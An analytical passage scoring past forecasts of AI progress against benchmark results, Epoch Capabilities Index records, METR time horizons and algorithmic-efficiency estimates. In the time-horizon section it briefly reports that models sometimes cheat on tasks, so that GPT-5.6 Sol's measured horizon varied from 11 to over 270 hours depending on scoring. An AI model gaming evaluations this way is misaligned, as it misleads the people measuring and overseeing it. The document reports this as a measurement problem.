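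A survey by the website AI Digest covered the same three benchmarks, plus OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people responded (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The table shows both sets of forecasts alongside the outcomes from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

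| Benchmark | Best score before the survey | Pimpale and colleagues | Survey median | Best score at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

Every forecast beat the naive forecast. On the first two benchmarks, the extrapolation's errors (about −6 and +16 points) were similar to the survey's (−7 and +20). On RE-Bench the survey was much closer, but Pimpale and colleagues had based the extrapolation on models tested with little effort to get the best out of them, and warned that it might be too low. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score within the first five months of the interval.

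The survey's respondents didn't all forecast from the same starting scores, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The announcement raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench Verified score to 71.7%. The median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath is impressive from someone who knew only of the 2% score, but less so from someone who answered in January, after the announcement.

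AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's benchmark forecasts as about right. That is fair for their average direction, but the errors were large enough to matter. On the logit scale, the four percentage forecasts missed by −0.5, +1.0, +0.6 and 0.0. If those errors are typical, an 80% band for a one-year forecast extends about one logit either way. For a forecast of 50%, the band would run from 27% to 73%. This may be too narrow, because the four errors are not independent.

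The respondents underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld, even though half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. From the reasons some gave, Epoch AI concludes that they underestimated Cybench partly because they didn't extrapolate the existing trend and partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected companies to optimize for the test and scores to climb quickly towards the maximum. Individual forecasters differed from the median. For example, one respondent reviewed their answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that they had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores overall.

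### Was the SWE-bench forecast really too high?

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could never pass those tests, its highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

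The observed 80.9% would then be 97% of the maximum possible score. If the forecast is read as 87% of the solvable problems, it was about 10 points too low instead of 6 points too high. But the maximum may well be higher than 84%. Epoch AI cites estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems contain errors, and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had tested. A problem may also be solvable even if its test rejects some correct solutions, because the test may accept others.

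OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, a flaw with the opposite effect. A model that has memorized the expected solution can pass even a badly written test, which raises its score without any gain in ability. With both flaws present, we can't tell whether this forecast was too high or too low as a forecast of programming ability. The flaws also affect the forecast that SWE-bench Verified scores would reach 90% around March 2026, since a model would probably need luck or memorized solutions to score that high.

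### Nine months of the Epoch Capabilities Index

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro led the ECI with a score of 154.7, and Epoch AI put the growth of the frontier at about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, 0.728 years later. The extrapolated score for that date is

154.7 + 15 × 0.728 = 165.6

Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The forecast was 1.4 points too low, or about five weeks of progress.

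Part of that error comes from a revision to GPT-5.2 Pro's score. Epoch AI estimates all models' abilities and all benchmarks' difficulties together, so new results can change old scores. Its September 2026 table gives GPT-5.2 Pro 155.1 points instead of 154.7, which reduces the error to 1.0. The next table starts from that revised score and applies the same growth rate to every record since.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Forecast | ECI | Error |
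|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 157.4 | 156.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.5 | 158.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 160.5 | 161.7 | +1.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166.0 | 167 | +1.0 |

These errors are no larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 153.0 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro and from 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. If the measurement errors of two such models are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so a miss of 1.4 points is not evidence that the pace has changed.

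A volatility band leads to the same conclusion if shocks accumulate. The nine records from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to GPT-5.2 Pro have a volatility of 4.7 points a year. The 80% random-walk band for 3 September 2026 extends about 7 points either way. Under the same assumption, an error of 1.4 points or less would occur about one time in five.

That band may be too wide, because faster and slower growth tend to alternate in those nine records, as they would with measurement error. The correlation between one change and the next is about −0.6. A straight line fitted to the same records gives a forecast of 163.8 for September, with an 80% band of 2.4 points either way and a 95% band of 4 points either way. GPT-6 Astra scored above the 80% band but within the 95% band. This is a mild sign of faster progress, unless shocks accumulate, in which case the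 score is unremarkable.

The forecast also depended on leaving out older data. Growth since GPT-4 in March 2023 had averaged 10.5 points a year, which would have given 162.7 for September, 4.3 points too low. The 15-point rate came from the period after the apparent break in April 2024, so the forecast relied on a break that was still uncertain. As with training compute, the target dates in the table are all days when a new model set a record. At the start of September, the record was still 162.5, about three points below the forecast.

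The end of the year will provide another test. At 15 points a year, the record should be about 171 on 31 December 2026. In an undated snapshot of the Manifold prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, traders put the median at about 174 and the chance of a final score below 170 at 28%.

### Why single benchmarks move so abruptly

The steady rise of the ECI is a poor guide to how quickly scores on a particular benchmark will change. Epoch AI fits an S-curve relating a model's ECI to its expected score on each benchmark, and if that curve is steep, a small gain in ECI corresponds to a large gain in the expected score.

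The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. According to QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation reports a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September.

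On ARC-AGI-3, a small error in the forecast ECI can cause a large error in the forecast score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an ECI of 155.0, scored 0.5%, and Claude Opus 5, with an ECI of 161.6, scored 30.2% in July, a rise of about 0.67 logits per ECI point. At that rate, if the true score were 72%, an ECI forecast 1.4 points too low would give a score forecast of 50%. Extending the same line to GPT-6 Astra's ECI of 167 gives 94%, which is 31 percentage points above the observed 62.7%.

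Extrapolating by date would have worked better here. A line through the logits of the March and July scores gives between 60% and 68% for 3 September, depending on the exact starting date in March. A straight line through the raw percentages gives about 40%. But two points can't provide an error band, and the logit extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in a starting score near zero. ARC Prize's paper first gave the best score at release as 0.37% and later as 0.50%. That revision of 0.13 percentage points is a change of 0.3 logits, as much as a change from 50% to 57%.

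Progress on benchmarks also looks more abrupt in hindsight than it is on average. Designers of new benchmarks often choose problems that current models fail, so scores start near zero, and the benchmarks whose scores then rise fastest get the most attention. A forecaster doesn't know in advance whether scores on a new benchmark will rise that fast.

### When the observed score is itself uncertain

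GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day because ARC Prize tested it with two different harnesses, the software that presents problems to a model and handles its responses. The lower score came from the standard harness ARC Prize uses to compare models, and the higher one from a harness that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The forecast of 94% was 31 points too high for the standard harness and 6 points too low for the other. On the logit scale, the gap between the two scores is larger than the rise in the best score since March.

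Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts of SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 because scores depended on the software used with the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their simple software, but 62.2% in the best public system using the same model. They forecast 54% for simple software and 87% for the best available. Against the best public score observed, 80.9%, the first forecast would be 27 points too low and the second 6 points too high, but only the second is a fair comparison because the first assumes simple software.

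Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) note in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* that rerunning the same test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using a different harness can change it by more than 5. They also predicted the scores of 27 new models using only data from older models and five of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points, which understates the error on the unknown scores because the five known scores were counted as predictions with no error. A forecaster who extrapolates a benchmark a year ahead has none of the future model's scores, so errors of 5 points should not be surprising.

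Corrections to the problems can also change what a forecast refers to. Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43, and GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% is 42 of those 43. A forecast from July 2025 referred to the original 50, some of which may have had wrong reference answers, so that a correct solution would have been marked wrong. Part of the rise from 5% to 97.6% could therefore come from the corrections, though they can hardly account for most of it. The best way to measure their effect is to run the same models on both versions and calculate the difference in logits.

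A forecast's measured error can change after the forecast has been resolved. Epoch AI first recorded the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the survey's error from 6 points to 13. RE-Bench's final score of 1.13 covers only five of its seven tasks. Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method* reports that the ECI has also changed and now uses each model's best result across all settings instead of scoring the settings separately.

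A forecaster can prevent some of these disputes by recording the benchmark version, the harness and the rule for choosing among results, and by saving a copy of the data at the forecast origin. Manifold's rules for the ECI market use the latest official scores at the end of the year, but let the resolver adjust those scores if their meaning has changed. An adjustment of two points would be larger than any of the five errors in the ECI table.

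## How well have extrapolations of task time horizons held up?

A model's task time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model completes such tasks at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Extrapolations of this measure have mostly been too low. Extending the long-run trend from early 2025 gave a horizon of about three hours by February 2026, but the measured value was twelve hours. Horizons have since become too long for the available tests to measure well, so the latest forecast errors are hard to score.

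### How METR measures a horizon

The measure comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task. Its length, t, is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate if nobody's time is usable.
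2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. A logistic curve relates success to task length: chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
4. A straight line through the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons, plotted against release date, gives the doubling time.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fitted curve has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so β is about 0.6. The curve implies a 66% chance of success on a four-hour task and 37% on a 30-hour task.

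Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. An early version of the paper gave 212 days, the figure cited in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The difference is too small to affect the test below.

### What the intervals leave out

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on thousands of random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The intervals therefore show how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. A 2026 METR note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, estimates several other uncertainties.

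| Source of uncertainty | In the interval? | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower |
| Errors in task lengths | No | Perhaps 30% lower, with a range from 0% to 60% |
| Leaving out public tasks | No | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, little change for most others |

The shape of the curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

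The errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any single horizon. But the interval for the slope doesn't account for future shocks or a change of pace. Their separate forecast for month-long tasks also excludes changes in the trend. They think their uncertainty comes mainly from such changes and from doubts about whether the tasks represent real work.

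### The March 2025 forecast

Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 and had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's table of January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later. At one doubling every 207 days, the forecast for that date is

60 × 2^(346/207) = 191 minutes

The measured value was 719 minutes, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3.8, or 1.9 doublings. Progress was about 13 months ahead of the trend.

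The original paper also raised the possibility of a faster trend, with a doubling time of 143 days for models from 2024. The table lists horizons in minutes and the forecast errors for both rates in doublings.

| Model | Release | Forecast at 207 days | Forecast at 143 days | Measured | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 | 77 | 121 | +0.8, +0.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 104 | 133 | 214 | +1.0, +0.7 |
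| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 225 | 320 | +1.1, +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 191 | 321 | 719 | +1.9, +1.2 |

With a doubling time of four months, the error for Claude Opus 4.6 would have been about 0.75 doublings.

All the errors are positive, but they provide little more evidence than one error would, because the forecasts start from the same model and cover overlapping periods. Much of the error had already appeared by April 2025, when o3 came out. Starting from o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduces the final error at the 207-day rate from 1.9 doublings to 1.1. Kwa and colleagues noticed that o3 was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and suggested that growth might have sped up.

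On 3 March 2026, METR removed a statistical penalty that had made its success curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. In this comparison, Claude Opus 4.6's 719 minutes includes the correction, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes does not. Even if the correction changed the 60 minutes by 20% in either direction, the error would still be between 1.6 and 2.2 doublings.

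The measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 is a larger source of doubt. On METR's private tasks alone, the model's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, which reduces the error at the 207-day rate to about 1.2 doublings. METR's attempt to correct for noise in the task lengths lowered that figure to 5 hours 20 minutes, almost exactly the forecast at the 143-day rate, although METR warns against relying on the adjustment. The long-run trend was too slow on any of these measurements, but the faster 143-day trend may have been about right.

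### Would an error band have covered the miss?

METR's interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days. Extrapolating with those two values gives time horizons of 254 and 163 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The measured horizon was 719 minutes, far outside that range, but the range accounts only for uncertainty in the growth rate.

A volatility band does better, and five of the frontier models in METR's original measurements are enough for a rough one: GPT-2 at 2 seconds, two versions of GPT-4 at 5.4 and 8.5 minutes, GPT-4o at 9.2 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56 minutes. Including others that METR measured in between, such as GPT-3 and o1, would make the volatility estimate more reliable. With these five, the random-walk formula for unevenly spaced dates gives a volatility of 0.9 doublings a year. Around the forecast of 191 minutes, the 80% band runs from about 1 to 9 hours and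 the 95% band from about 25 minutes to 24 hours. The measured 12 hours is outside the 80% band but inside the 95% band, and an error at least that large in either direction would occur about 13% of the time.

If shocks don't accumulate, the result looks worse. A straight line through the same five horizons forecasts about two hours, with a 95% band that ends just under 11 hours. As with the break in *TasteVal*, the noise model determines whether Claude Opus 4.6 was a moderately surprising result or a sign that the trend had changed.

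### The start date matters more than the interval

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and gave three doubling times, each based on data starting in a different year. These rates predate GPT-6 Astra, so they allow a second test.

The outcome comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about a work week. In the table, a work week is 40 hours, and the extrapolation starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

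| Data used | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Forecast for GPT-6 Astra | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 14 hours | +1.5 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 24 hours | +0.7 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 49 hours | −0.3 |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 multiplies the one-year forecast by almost five. By comparison, the upper end of the 95% interval for growth since 2019 implies only about 1.5 times as much growth in a year as the lower end. For growth since 2023, the ratio is 2.2. Neither interval gives a forecast as high as 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. METR published no interval for the growth rate since 2024, which gave the best forecast here.

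This test is less reliable than the first because the outcome is second-hand and rounded, and the November update uses new tasks. A new task suite can change the trend by itself. When METR replaced its original suite with the January one, the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, and GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises a one-year forecast from 10-fold growth to 17-fold.

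The gain in ability needed to double a time horizon also varies along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A modest gain in ability could therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a much larger gain.

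Frontier models were crossing this flat region in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rapid growth in their time horizons may have been an artefact of the scale. That can't explain the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, when horizons were above 30 minutes throughout and doubled every 97 days.

### The measurement ceiling

The January suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had usable human times for five of them. No task is longer than 30 hours. Once a model's horizon approaches that length, few tasks remain that it usually fails, so the success curve for longer tasks is mostly extrapolated. METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in its February 2026 progress report (METR, 2026).

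METR warns in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It added the warning in May 2026, along with a horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a doubling time of 207 days gives 4.3 hours for the day of that update, so the forecast was at least 1.9 doublings too low. Leaving such results out would make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, because only models with long horizons reach the 16-hour limit.

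Adding more tasks reduces the uncertainty in horizon estimates, but slowly. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 reduced the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's 95% interval from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file put the horizon at about 4.9 hours after the March correction, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. That interval spans almost two doublings, as much as the forecast error in the first test.

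A model may also cheat, passing a task without doing it as intended. METR's estimate of the time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored such runs. The measured outcome therefore varies by more than 4.6 doublings, so almost any recent extrapolation could count as a success or a failure.

The November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This should raise the ceiling on measurable horizons, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that task difficulty won't necessarily keep rising with human completion time as it has so far. If difficulty rises more slowly beyond 30 hours, horizons could increase sharply without a comparable gain in ability. If it rises faster, horizon growth could slow even while ability keeps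 improving at the same pace.

### Has growth sped up, or is it levelling off?

Kwa and colleagues tested linear and hyperbolic curves in 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than either. Under a hyperbolic trend, the doubling time shrinks instead of staying constant as it does under an exponential, and the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. Kwa and colleagues consider an infinite horizon possible, since a sufficiently general AI might have no limit on the length of task it could do.

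Later data weaken the case for steady exponential growth since 2019. The next table shows growth between pairs of models. It uses the original suite for the first row, the January suite for the next two, and a time horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

| From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 203 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 174 days |
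| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 113 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97 days |

These doubling times fit continuous acceleration, but they also fit a single speedup around 2024 followed by a steady exponential. Distinguishing the two would require a clear difference between the last two rows, but a twofold error in GPT-6 Astra's horizon would put the last doubling time anywhere from 72 to 148 days. Faisal gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is no faster than METR's January figure of 89 days, so there is no clear sign of further acceleration, though the two figures come from different tasks.

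Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed the opposite in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, that growth in hours has started to slow. They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest being GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the slowdown begins, was 6 June 2025. On the raw scale, the sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so comparing errors on the raw scale favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the two fits minimize different errors.

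A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Horizons on the original suite were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the paper's ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. In December 2025, two months before the paper, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. That measurement had a wide interval, but Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling even on private tasks with the noise adjustment. The failure resembles the bias in Wagenvoort's simulations, where S-curves fitted to early data level off too soon.

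Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, which later data haven't clearly refuted. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for base abilities and one for the reasoning that developers began adding in 2024. Growth can then look exponential as long as a new technology takes over when the old one slows. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so the product can rise less than fourfold after June 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon doesn't test that limit, because the record in June was already above the range METR could measure.

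They presented both curves to show that data on past horizons can't rule out a plateau, not as rigorous forecasts. The data can't guarantee exponential growth either, because that depends on developers finding new sources of growth.

### Forecasts that may already be out of date

Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 in their summary (the upper end is mid-2031 elsewhere in the paper). Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.8 doublings short of that horizon. Even if growth had returned to one doubling every 207 days after its release, the horizon would reach 167 hours in April 2028, slightly before the interval begins. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the same slow rate gives November 2027, and a doubling time of 3.6 months gives April 2027.

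Expert forecasts also look too low. By May 2026, measured horizons had nearly reached the Forecasting Research Institute panel's median forecasts for the end of the year.

A separate series measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* compares the model with an extrapolation from data up to April 2026. The median forecast was that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour, so the 2028 level arrived more than a year early. The estimate is so wide because this suite is also close to saturation.

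All these errors concern tasks with a checkable answer, and forecasts may err in the other direction on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those extrapolations imply. Four months is short, and the tasks differ from METR's, so the slower growth doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

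A measured time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success matched the contractors' times better. Using maintainers' times instead of contractors' would therefore shorten a horizon by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which is larger than the error in the March 2025 forecast.

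## Can forecasts of algorithmic efficiency be checked at all?

Forecasts of algorithmic efficiency can be checked only if they are narrowly worded. Researchers combine each model's training compute, a measure of its performance and a statistical model that links the two to estimate how much less compute a given performance needs than it used to. A forecast is therefore checked against another estimate, whose uncertainty interval is often wider than the forecast error.

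### Compute needed for a fixed score

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown retrained open-source image-recognition models and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The best model from 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across six models, the compute required halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold efficiency gain per year.

According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the measured gain from better algorithms depends on the chosen score. Older methods can reach an easy score with some extra compute, so the gain looks small. They might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, so nearly all the progress looks like it comes from better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows how much this choice matters. The last column converts its halving times into yearly gains.

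| Required accuracy | Halving time in months | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9-fold |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* gives an overall estimate that the field's algorithmic efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude), with an 80% interval from 1.8-fold to 6.0-fold.

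### Fitting a scaling law

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing a single score. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss, or average error in predicting text, from its size N and the amount of training data D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that a larger model or more data can't remove. The paper replaces model size N and data D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year, then fits the formula to past models. If later models have a lower loss than their size and data predict, the regression attributes the difference to algorithms. The estimated efficiency gain is about 3-fold a year for 2012–2023, excluding any training after the initial pre-training on text.

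Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this method assumes every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the regression overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

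Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the regression. Estimating the rate of progress involves dividing by β, so the estimate could be about nine times too high on the log scale. Correcting for that would reduce 3-fold progress a year to 1.13-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

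### Stitching benchmarks together

In December 2025, Ho and colleagues used the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate efficiency in another way. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

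A small error in k has a large effect because k is in the exponent. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20-fold. Across the three generations, the intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. The choice of method matters about as much. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives 2.7-fold a year, but an ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold. Over three years, those rates compound to 20-fold and 8,000-fold, though both come from largely the same data.

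### From 5-fold to 216,000-fold in three years

The highest estimates come from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen levels on the index, he found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

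The rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Without the highest rate, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to 25-fold. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the high rates. Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the wide spread suggested that the method was unreliable.

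Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, which also includes post-training. The table compounds each central estimate over three years.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range for the yearly gain | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7-fold | – | 5-fold |
| 2024 scaling-law regression | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | 27-fold |
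| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) | 216-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 1,000-fold |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 2 to 30,000 (across levels) | about 4,000-fold |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | as above | 216,000-fold |

If the yearly rate stays constant, Epoch AI's 80% interval compounds to an efficiency gain of between 8-fold and 125,000-fold over three years. Two people who forecast gains of 27-fold and 4,000-fold could both claim to be right.

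### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different quantities. Scher measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Frontier progress is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models at a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require training a huge model with outdated methods, which developers have little reason to do.

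Later developers can catch up faster by learning from a model that already exists. In distillation, a large model's outputs help train a smaller one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Distillation reduced the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it wouldn't have let anyone build a better model than BERT with the same total compute. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models they knew were distilled from their main estimate, whereas Scher included them because catching up normally involves learning from existing models.

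Applying a catch-up rate to the frontier could greatly overestimate future capabilities. If frontier efficiency improved 16-fold a year while training compute grew 5-fold, the combined effect would equal 80-fold growth in compute. With a k of 0.168, capability would then rise by 0.74 units a year, or by 0.96 if efficiency improved 60-fold. Ho and colleagues observed a rise of 0.55. This suggests that frontier progress is slower than catch-up, but the result depends on k. With Llama 3.1's k of 0.12, the 16-fold rate implies a rise of 0.53, close to the observed figure.

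### When the estimate of the past changes

One published forecast is old enough to show how hard it is to score forecasts of algorithmic efficiency. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, which forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares this with Epoch AI's later figure of 3-fold a year and concludes that the assumption was the report's biggest mistake. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to 3.7-fold and 3-fold a year to 243-fold, a difference of six doublings.

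However, the 3-fold rate is an average for 2012–2023, and most of those years came before the forecast. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether progress sped up after 2020. The table breaks the error into steps.

| Rate | Gain per year | Doublings per year | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | 1.3-fold | 0.38 | |
| Hernandez and Brown, her main source | 1.7-fold | 0.75 | Her downward adjustment |
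| Erdil and Besiroglu, also for images | 2.5-fold | 1.33 | Revised estimate of the past |
| 2024 regression, for language | 3-fold | 1.58 | Changed definition |

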